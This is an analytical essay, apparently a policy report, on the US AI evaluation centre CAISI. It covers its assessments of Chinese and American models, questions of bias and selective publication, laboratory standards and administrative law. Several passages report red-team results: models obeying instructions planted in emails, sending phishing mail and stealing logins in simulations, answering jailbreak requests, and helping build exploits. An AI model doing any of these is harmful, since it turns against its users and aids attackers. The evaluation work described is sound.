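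CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- **Performance.** The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.
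- **Cost.** One American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** In a hijacking attack, somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to make it do something harmful. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than the leading American models. In simulations they sent phishing emails and stole login details.
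- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said, and he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He also credited his department with setting the standards and driving American innovation. CAISI's text is more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not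 a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general". Within days Representative Darin LaHood was hoping the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

In December 2025, CAISI published a table of scores with a later evaluation. The table covers eight capability benchmarks and most of the models in the September report, so readers can compare the Secretary's summary with the measurements.

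| Benchmark (% correct, CAISI) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
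| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 leads V3.1 on all eight tests, so the claim that the best American model was ahead holds for any selection of them. "Trailing far behind" fits the cyber tests but hardly fits MMLU-Pro, where less than a point separates the two. The ranking of Opus 4 and V3.1 depends on which tests are selected, much as it did for the invented models. Opus 4 averages 60% and V3.1 44% on the three cyber and software tests, but V3.1 averages 81% and Opus 4 76% on GPQA and the two mathematics tests. V3.1 also leads gpt-oss, the only American model in the set that anyone can download, on six of the eight tests. The release led with the finding that DeepSeek lags behind the best American model, though on the same scores DeepSeek was also ahead of the American model you can run yourself.

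### Criticisms and outside checks

The cost result drew the most specific objections. A heading in the release says that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the evidence under it concerns a single American model, GPT-5-mini. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, points out that CAISI compared the prices the companies charge for access over the internet, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. It adds that DeepSeek had just released newer versions which, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, cut those prices by more than half at the same performance. If the price halved and nothing else changed, DeepSeek would have gone from more expensive than GPT-5-mini to about 23% cheaper. The timing may be innocent, since any evaluation has to stop adding models at some point.

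Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects to the way the report treats risk, because someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in China, while someone who downloads the model and runs it at home sends nothing. This objection is fair against Lutnick's blanket warning about foreign AI, but weaker against the findings on hijacking and jailbreaking, because a model that follows planted instructions will also follow them on the user's own computer.

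Outside evidence supports CAISI's finding on jailbreaking. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a study by Cisco, the network equipment company, found that DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini blocked 64%. Cisco sells security products, and it tested different American models than CAISI did, so this isn't a replication. But Cisco didn't follow CAISI's method and still found a gap in the same direction.

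CAISI's relations with the American developers also bear on the hijacking result. OpenAI made three of the four American models. Eighteen days before the DeepSeek release, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described how CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent product. CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack into a method that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. That 50% isn't comparable to the DeepSeek figures, because an attack that experts design for one product is much stronger than a standard benchmark. The work does show that CAISI looked hard for faults in an American product. But the two companies were treated differently. OpenAI announced its own weaknesses in a post about a successful partnership to find and fix them, while the government announced DeepSeek's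 in a release about American dominance.

None of this shows that CAISI altered a score or picked a benchmark to make American models win. The largest gaps (94% against 8%) are so wide that a modest change in method would be unlikely to reverse them. The visible slant is in the presentation, especially the Secretary's statement and the heading on cost. The arrangement also made bias possible in the choice of tests, and outsiders could not fully check for it because some of the benchmarks were private.

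### From Kimi K2 to GLM-5.2

CAISI's later assessments have become more mixed. If it were bending its tests to suit the Commerce Department, they should keep producing the same message.

In December 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind American models on agentic cyber and software tasks. It called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, which seems to understate the gain on CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. On SMT 2025 Kimi scored 93.1%, higher than GPT-5. CAISI also found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, a distinction it would probably have left out if it were writing propaganda.

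CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in May, uses a more elaborate method borrowed from exam research, called item response theory. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fits all the θ and δ values at once, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas and, within an area, to each benchmark. It then converts capability to a scale on which a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time.

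CAISI also chose the weighting rule. It measured abstract reasoning with one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counted as much as three mathematics contests together. V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 against 63% for Opus 4.6, but was slightly ahead in all three contests. CAISI estimated that V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models about two months old.

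Both sides chose their own benchmarks and had an interest in the result. CAISI has the better defence. It says that it committed to its suite beforehand, and the suite included tasks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on, whereas a model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark. However, two of V4's three largest deficits against Opus 4.6 came on benchmarks that CAISI had built. One of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, is not public, and in May CAISI had yet to publish a full description of it. The third was on ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation built, so the evidence that V4 trails does not come only from CAISI's own benchmarks.

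The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted its chart, which showed the gap widening, with an index from Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stayed roughly constant. The disagreement may be partly about units. If progress speeds up, a steady lag of eight months becomes a growing gap in points, and CAISI claims in its text only that the lag tends to be about eight months. But what readers conclude depends on which chart they see.

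CAISI reversed its earlier message on cost. It looked for an American model that was neither much worse than V4 on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is the strongest evidence in the series against a simple story of bias, because the centre published a result that went against its department's earlier line, using a comparison model that its own filter had selected.

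CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, a month after the administration had stopped the centre's reports on models, so the halt evidently allowed an exception for at least one Chinese model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, also found strong technical skill, including in writing custom exploits.

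The security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a marked change from DeepSeek's record a year earlier. But it gave way sooner than the closed American models to attacks that an automated system tailored to it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

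For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, without which scores were 5–10% lower, so it tried to show the model at its best. For the safeguard tests, however, it ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on and the Chinese models with no extra filters. CAISI explains that this matches how people would use each model, through a company's service for the American models and on their own servers for the Chinese ones. It warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. This set-up is a sensible way to test how safe each model is as people will use it. Testing whether Chinese developers train their models to be less careful would require turning the filters off on both sides. Because CAISI chose the question as well as running the tests, it was free to pick either approach.

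### What the laboratory standards ask for

Other industries have long dealt with conflicts of interest among testers, and some of that experience has gone into international standards. ISO and the IEC publish ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17065 for certifiers, which decide whether products meet requirements, and 17011 for accreditors, which check that laboratories and certifiers are competent. None of these standards appears in CAISSI's published mandate. Only 17025 closely fits the centre's present work, because it neither certifies nor accredits anybody. The other two are useful for comparison, and would matter much more if Congress gave CAISSI new powers.

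| Clause | What it asks for | CAISSI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 17025, 4.1.1–4.1.2 | A structure and a management that protect impartiality | Doubtful. The centre that tests models also has to represent American AI interests abroad |
| 17025, 4.1.3 | No commercial, financial or other pressure that compromises results | At risk. Developers can withdraw access, and the parent department promotes American AI |
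| 17025, 4.1.4 | A continuing search for risks to impartiality, including those from governance and contracts | The mandate includes no such duty |
| 17025, 4.1.5 | Proof that the laboratory removes or reduces each risk it finds | Partly met. CAISI committed to its V4 benchmarks in advance and reproduced some of the developers' scores |
| 17025, 7.2.2 | Validation of methods that the laboratory developed itself | Partly met. CAISI explains its statistics, but outsiders cannot run its private benchmarks |
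| 17025, 7.7.2 | Comparison with other laboratories' results where possible | Partly met. NIST reports joint work with the British institute |
| 17065, 4.2.6 | No designing or making of the certified product, and no consultancy for clients | Mostly met. CAISSI builds no commercial models, though it helps developers to fix flaws |
| 17065, 5.2 | A mechanism with balanced interests, free to act independently if management ignores its advice | Not met. The consortium is the nearest thing, and NIST controls its members' public statements |
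| 17065, 7.5–7.6 | Review and decision by people who did not do the evaluation | Met in outline for GPT-5.6, since other Commerce officials authorised the release |
| 17011, 4.4 | No accreditor that offers the services it accredits others to perform | Not applicable today. CAISSI would fail if it licensed private evaluators and kept testing models itself |

ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use methods it developed itself, provided it validates them and keeps the records. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to own the scheme it certifies against. A body that writes a standard and tests against it therefore breaks no rule by doing so, and these ISO standards offer little support for the argument that the combination is improper in itself.

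CAISSI's weak points are its other missions and the lack of anyone with both the access to see a problem and the freedom to announce it. Clause 5.2 of 17065 is the most demanding on this point, because it expects outsiders to see the information they need and to be able to go to, for example, the authorities or the accreditor if management overrides them. Some members of NIST's consortium have the expertise for that job, but the consortium's agreements give them no such right.

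## Who controls the record of an evaluation

Outsiders could dispute the benchmarks and prices in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation because CAISI published them. When an office publishes only some of its results, outsiders have less to dispute, and they may not know what is missing.

### What the record contains

The record of an evaluation includes the plan (what the office meant to test, how, and against which threshold), the exact version of the model, the access the developer gave, the raw results, the final report, and any changes to the report before its release.

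CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a good part of the evaluation's record. CAISI explains that it ran a compressed version of the model, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that compression had not worsened the model's performance, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The assessment reports summary scores with error margins but not the raw results, and it doesn't show what changed before release.

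CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on July 8, the date on the report's cover, and released it on July 17. The report gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so somebody edited it after July 8. That edit is harmless, but readers can spot it only because it includes a date.

The next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a joint British and American test of a Chinese model. It is harder to follow because it has an update date of August 12 but no list of changes. It also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on web browser software, though CAISI had reported 21.4% six days earlier. The difference may come from variation between runs or a change in the set-up, but the page gives no reason for it.

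### How accurate reports can mislead

An office that controls the record can suppress, delay, edit or classify a report, or release some reports and not others, all without publishing a false number.

In a hypothetical example, an office carries out 20 evaluations, of which 12 are favourable to the models and 8 are adverse. It publishes 10 of the favourable reports and 2 of the adverse ones.

| Invented figures | Favourable | Adverse | Adverse share |
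|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations carried out | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Reports published, if the office chooses | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Reports published by month 20, if adverse ones wait ten months | 12 | 4 | 25% |

The office published 83% of its favorable reports and 25% of its adverse ones. Readers therefore see 2 adverse reports out of 12, or 17%, when the true share is 40%. The office can truthfully say that it withheld reports of both kinds. A reader who knew the two publication rates could calculate the true share, but only the office knows them.

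The last row shows the effect of delay. Suppose the office runs one evaluation a month, with the adverse results spread evenly, and publishes favourable reports at once but adverse ones after ten months. After 20 months, only the four adverse reports from the first half are out. The office has suppressed nothing, yet only 25% of the published reports are adverse. Delay also does more damage in AI than in most fields, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time the report appears.

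Knowing the number of tests helps a little. If readers knew that the office had run 20, they could tell that eight results were missing and that the adverse share lay between 10% (if all eight were favourable) and 50% (if all eight were adverse). That range is wide, but it is less misleading than the 17% calculated from the other 12 results alone. Classification can prevent even this check, because an office may not be free to reveal that a classified test took place.

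CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to a CAISI notice reported in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. The public has seen only a handful of reports. The gap doesn't prove selective publication, because the rest may include routine tests and work that the developers' agreements keep private, but outsiders can't rule it out.

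A department that promotes American AI also benefits from bad news about Chinese models but not about American ones, so any selection would be most likely to leave out reports on American models.

### The NIST study that stayed unpublished

In one known case, a withheld report contained criticism of the government's own guidance. The report covered a two-day exercise in October 2024, in which about 40 AI researchers attacked AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in such tests. The participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

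The participants also tested AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, by using it to classify what they found. Wired, which revealed the unpublished report in August 2025, wrote that the participants had found some of the guide's risk categories too poorly defined to be useful in practice.

One participant confirmed in a short post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group had written a report that never came out. The participant dated this to January 2025, the month President Trump took office, and added "draw your own conclusions". The claim that politics was the reason rests on anonymous accounts.

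The case matches the pattern that the four premises predict, since NIST had evidence against its own guidance and readers of that guidance did not get it. But the reported motive was fear of a clash with the new administration, and no public evidence shows that NIST was protecting its guide. The criticism of the guide was also fairly mild. Whatever the motive, organisations that used the guide in those seven months did so without that evidence.

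The story came out because outsiders did the testing and knew what they had written. CAISSI's ordinary tests involve its own staff and developers who have signed agreements, so a missing report would be less likely to come out that way.

### The American record in 2026

The events of 2026 involve several offices, and the evidence for them varies. Anyone can see some of the events, such as a resignation or a missing web page, but the explanations for them come mostly from unnamed officials.

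The changes began with the removal of Collin Burns in April. According to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, but that explanation is not official.

When CAISI announced its three new testing agreements in May, Burns's successor, Chris Fall, spoke of the need for "independent, rigorous measurement science", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials then instructed CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order. The agreements seem to have stayed in place.

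The June 2 order behind the classified cyber benchmarks, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to share the resulting assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention sharing them with the public. Before deciding on the threshold, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the Department of War. The order gives the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role in designing the process, but does not require the NSA's director to consult the Secretary on the threshold. A developer may therefore learn how the government rated its model, while NIST's CAISI, which has tested more models than any other civilian office, has no guaranteed role in the rating.

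The following week, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, the Journal reported. This report also relied on people familiar with the matter. Speaking on the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied it, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross.

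The Journal's sources described a dispute over authority. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and others were upset because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. None of this suggests that CAISI was hiding a flaw in its own methods. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving CAISI's power. The company may have respected CAISI's technical skill, or preferred a tester it already knew to security officials who might delay its products.

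Fall resigned on July 20, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Fall confirmed the resignation to Axios and that the Commerce Department said a permanent successor could arrive within weeks.

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote about the government's limits on access to models but did not ask about the halt. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify by September 1 both the halt and the missing notice. Khanna writes in his letter that Fall resigned, but in a later question he describes both Burns and Fall as ousted.

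Khanna is in the minority party, so he cannot force an answer, and the department's record with other Democrats gives little reason to expect one. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, not CAISI specifically.

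The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the rules of the voluntary testing framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group wants a court to stop agencies from withholding records that are not classified. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The suit would not open CAISSI's files in any case, because the Commerce Department defendant in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) is the department's export control bureau, not NIST.

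The Associated Press revealed the informal reporting line to the White House in November, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The claim rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that staff closer to the president might gain prominence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions.

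No published account gives an example of an official changing a test result, but the reporting line would make such a change harder to detect. A formal order to withhold a report may leave a document that Congress or a court can request, while an informal request may leave no record. An acting director who has another job, and whose predecessors lasted four days and three months, is also in a weak position to refuse.

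### What stopped, and when

The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because several kinds of work appeared after the June halt.

| Kind of publication | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reports on Chinese models | Continued at first: GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Kimi K3 on July 23, with an update on August 12 |
| Findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda | Missing from both July reports |
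| Reports devoted to American models | None evident since June |
| American models' scores | Appeared as comparisons in the July reports |
| Guidance | Continued: practices for incidents with AI agents on October 16 |
| Notice of the new testing agreements | Removed in May |

The halt covered model assessments from the start, so the guidance does not contradict it. The two July reports are harder to explain, because they would have broken a halt on every assessment. If officials had wanted only a pause while agencies met the order's 60-day deadline, it should have ended around August 1 and more assessments should have followed. No newer one seems to have appeared by the time of the Associated Press report. Officials probably either made an exception for Chinese models or began approving reports one at a time. They may then have tightened the halt after the summer, or the small, leaderless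 office may have fallen behind.

The public may also have lost less in June than the word "halt" implies, because CAISI's main model reports in the preceding nine months had been about Chinese models too. The halt may have prevented CAISI from publishing its own report on a model such as GPT-5.6, but outsiders don't know whether it planned one.

The July reports do contain information about American models. In CAISI's tests, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking challenges, against GLM-5.2's 39.3%. These figures show that the strongest American models were much better at offensive cyber work, but the reports include them to show how far the Chinese model trails. A report on Mythos Preview itself could have presented the same 57.2% as a warning.

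Khanna cites press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship. Simple patriotic bias would not explain this, because the AI Action Plan had called for such findings and the results on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking had embarrassed their Chinese developers. He wants to know whether CAISI will test for propaganda in future, because the public can't tell a suppressed result from a test that CAISI never ran.

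### The legal tools of secrecy

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, the agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A 1965 Senate report, quoted in a court filing by Democracy Defenders Fund (2025), describes the law's aim as "a general philosophy of full agency disclosure" unless a statute clearly exempts the information.

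Four of the exemptions matter most for AI tests. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from somebody else, such as a developer. Exemption 5 covers internal advice and deliberation, which usually includes drafts.

Exemption 4 doesn't naturally fit CAISSI's own test results, because CAISSI produced them rather than obtaining them from the developer. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, as later amended, can fill this gap. It requires a federal laboratory to protect trade secrets that a company brings to a project under a cooperative research and development agreement, the contract that members of NIST's AI consortium normally sign. The laboratory's director may also withhold results of the joint work for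 up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had the company supplied them.

Five years is far longer than most frontier models stay in use, so this protection could outlast any public interest in the result. However, it is discretionary, covers only commercial information, and applies only to agreements of this legal type. The 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda, and their texts are not public, so the public cannot confirm what they protect.

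Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects deliberative papers, and is meant to let officials argue frankly before they decide. It does not normally protect plain facts. The law can therefore protect the drafts and comments that would show who softened a finding, while leaving the final scores open to release.

Classification works differently, because an official with the proper authority decides in advance that disclosure could harm national security. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the information must belong to a listed category, such as technology relating to national security or the vulnerabilities of systems, and the official must be able to describe the damage. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal an administrative error, prevent embarrassment to an agency or restrain competition, so an agency could not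 lawfully classify a test because its own benchmark had failed.

That rule is hard for outsiders to enforce. They would need to know that the document exists and what it contains, and judges tend to defer to officials on the likely harm to security. Under the June order, the benchmarking process is also classified, so a flaw in the NSA's method would probably be classified for legitimate reasons, without anybody having to hide it.

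A move into the White House could also limit what the public can obtain under FOIA. The Act covers agencies, including some White House offices, but courts have held that it doesn't cover the president's immediate staff or offices that only advise the president. Test results that CAISI holds as part of NIST would still be agency records, but advice about those results might not be once it reached the president's closest aides.

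### Which parts need secrecy

There are real reasons for secrecy besides the risk of helping attackers. A developer that shares an unreleased model doesn't want competitors to learn how it works. A test office doesn't want developers to get hold of its questions, because they could train their models on them. But each of these reasons justifies keeping only part of a record secret.

| Part of the record | Good reasons to withhold | What could usually be public |
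|---|---|---|
| Plan | Test questions and details of weapons tasks | Subjects tested, type of method, date on which the office fixed the threshold |
| Model version | Name and existence of an unreleased product | Version and settings, after launch |
| Access given | The developer's security arrangements | Length of access, and whether safeguards were on |
| Raw results | Working attacks, dangerous answers, trade secrets in transcripts | Scores, error margins, number of attempts |
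| Report | Passages that repeat the material above | Main findings |
| Changes before release | The dangerous or secret text that an editor removed | Who asked for each change, and on what ground |

CAISI's own reports show that an evaluator can publish results while keeping sensitive details private. CAISI published how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions but kept the questions private. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but they published no instructions that an attacker could follow.

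Even a bare finding can be dangerous. When CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit, it warned defenders but also showed attackers which model to download. Publication was probably right, because the model was already available and Z.ai could not fix copies on other people's computers. By contrast, the developer of a closed American model can fix a flaw, so a short delay before publication protects users. CAISI and OpenAI, for example, disclosed the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent as part of an account of fixing them. Once the flaw is fixed, that reason for delay no longer applies.

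The hardest item is the NSA's threshold. A developer that knew the exact figure could tune a model to score just below it, so there is a good case for keeping the number secret. But secrecy would also let officials move the threshold after seeing a score. The agency could limit that risk by recording when it set the threshold and letting a few cleared outsiders check whether it did so before the test.

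The need for developers' consent is another reason to withhold information, including the findings themselves. Companies may stop giving CAISSI access if a test leads to bad publicity. This is a serious practical argument, but, like the wish to avoid embarrassment, it isn't about security or trade secrets. It would justify withholding adverse results more than any others, which is the pattern in the invented example.

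## When the body that tests also decides

A skewed or missing test result does the most damage when it affects a decision to allow, delay or block a model. The American testing centre cannot make such decisions, though the department that houses it can. In the European Union, one office helps write the rules, tests models and can start the process of imposing a fine. Courts have long considered whether the same people may both investigate and judge, and they have been more permissive than one might expect.

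### Judges in their own cause

Discussions of this conflict usually start from the maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause. In an English case of 1610, the College of Physicians in London had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. The college had brought the charge that it decided, and it kept half of such fines. Edward Coke, one of the judges, objected that the college could not be both judge and party. Modern American courts are much more concerned about a financial stake in the outcome than about one body both bringing and deciding a charge.

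The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin board of practising physicians could investigate other doctors, temporarily suspend their licences and refer cases to prosecutors. In 1973 it investigated Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, for allegedly practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic and splitting fees. The board questioned witnesses in a closed hearing, where Larkin's lawyer could be present but could not cross-examine them. It then announced a second hearing to decide whether to suspend Larkin's licence. A lower court stopped that hearing because the board would be judging charges that came from its own investigation.

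The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court. It held that combining investigation and judgement does not, "without more", breach due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A challenger has to overcome a "presumption of honesty and integrity" and show that, given how people actually think, the risk of bias is too high to accept. The Court noted that a judge who signs an arrest warrant may also preside at the trial. It also relied on an earlier case in which members of the Federal Trade Commission had told Congress that a pricing system in the cement industry was illegal before they heard a case about it. The Court had allowed them to hear the case because the companies could produce evidence and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing.

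The Court gave two examples of when the risk is too high: the decision-maker has a financial interest in the outcome, or has suffered personal abuse from the party being judged. It also described, without endorsing them, lower-court rulings against a commissioner whose speech showed that he had already partly made up his mind, and against another who, as an employee, had worked on the same investigation. A challenger therefore needs evidence about particular people or procedures, not just about how the body is organised.

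The Supreme Court has cited an appeals court ruling on a situation similar to AI testing. The Civil Aeronautics Board had published a report blaming a pilot for a crash, and then reviewed the suspension of his rating. The appeals court allowed this, partly because Congress had ordered the board to investigate crashes. By that reasoning, an agency that had published an unfavorable test report on a model could probably still decide whether to license the model.

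Some lawyers think the doctrine has weakened since. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a judge who, as district attorney, had approved seeking the death penalty against a man could not later hear his case. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (2018) argues that the ruling raises a substantial question about agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigate, bring and judge cases.

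*Withrow* gives less support to a body that judges its own work. The Court reasoned that the Wisconsin board could later clear Larkin without admitting a mistake, because finding "probable cause" is only a preliminary step. In a footnote, it set aside cases in which an official reviews his own earlier decision, and noted that when the law requires a decision to be reviewed, someone else must do it. A testing office that asks whether its own benchmark missed a danger is closer to those cases than to Larkin's, because it cannot report a missed danger without admitting a mistake.

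Due process is only an analogy here. It protects a person whom the government is about to deprive of something, such as a licence. A developer may therefore have a claim if a test is too harsh, but if it is too lenient, the developer is content and the public, who bear the risk, normally have no due process claim.

### Section 554(d) and a licence to release a model

Congress has gone further than the Constitution requires in separating investigators from decision-makers within an agency. Under 5 U.S.C. § 554(d), part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision, except openly as a witness or counsel. The official who hears the evidence may not be supervised by investigators or prosecutors.

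According to *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* (Shulman, 1981), a minority of the committee whose 1941 report led to the Act wanted a stricter separation than the Act requires. They proposed that one agency make the rules and another decide the cases, much as the Tax Court is separate from the tax authority. The majority rejected this as costly and unnecessary for fairness.

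The firewall does not apply to the heads of the agency, so the members of a commission may approve a charge and later vote on it, as the Wisconsin board did.

It also does not apply to applications for initial licences. Shulman explains that Congress saw little harm in letting expert staff advise the decision-maker privately in these cases, because it thought deciding whether to grant a new licence was more like making policy than judging past conduct.

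That exception would matter a great deal if Congress required a licence to release an advanced model, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act in effect would. The staff who had tested a model could advise the licensing official in private, and could defend their test against criticism from the developer or outside experts with nobody there to reply. But the official would probably decide worse without their advice, since testers know things about a model that don't fit in a report.

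The firewall would apply again when the agency wanted to suspend or revoke a licence. But developers replace their models every few months, so most of the important decisions would probably concern new ones. The Senate committee behind the 1946 Act said that agencies should not use the exception when a case is "accusatory in form" and depends on sharply disputed facts. If the agency accused a developer of faking its safety results, for instance, the testers should stay out of the decision. But that caveat is in the committee's report, not in the Act, and Shulman found that later congressional committees read the exception without it.

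Section 554 might not apply to an AI licence at all. It covers only decisions that a statute requires an agency to make on the record after a hearing, and it excludes military and foreign affairs functions and decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The drafters had in mind work such as grading grain and inspecting locomotives, where the inspector's judgement would settle the matter even after a hearing. An agency could argue that testing a model is the same kind of work. The comparison seems weak to me as policy, because graders agree on how to grade grain, while experts still dispute what many AI tests measure. But a court might accept it, so if Congress wanted a firewall, it would have to write one into the licensing law.

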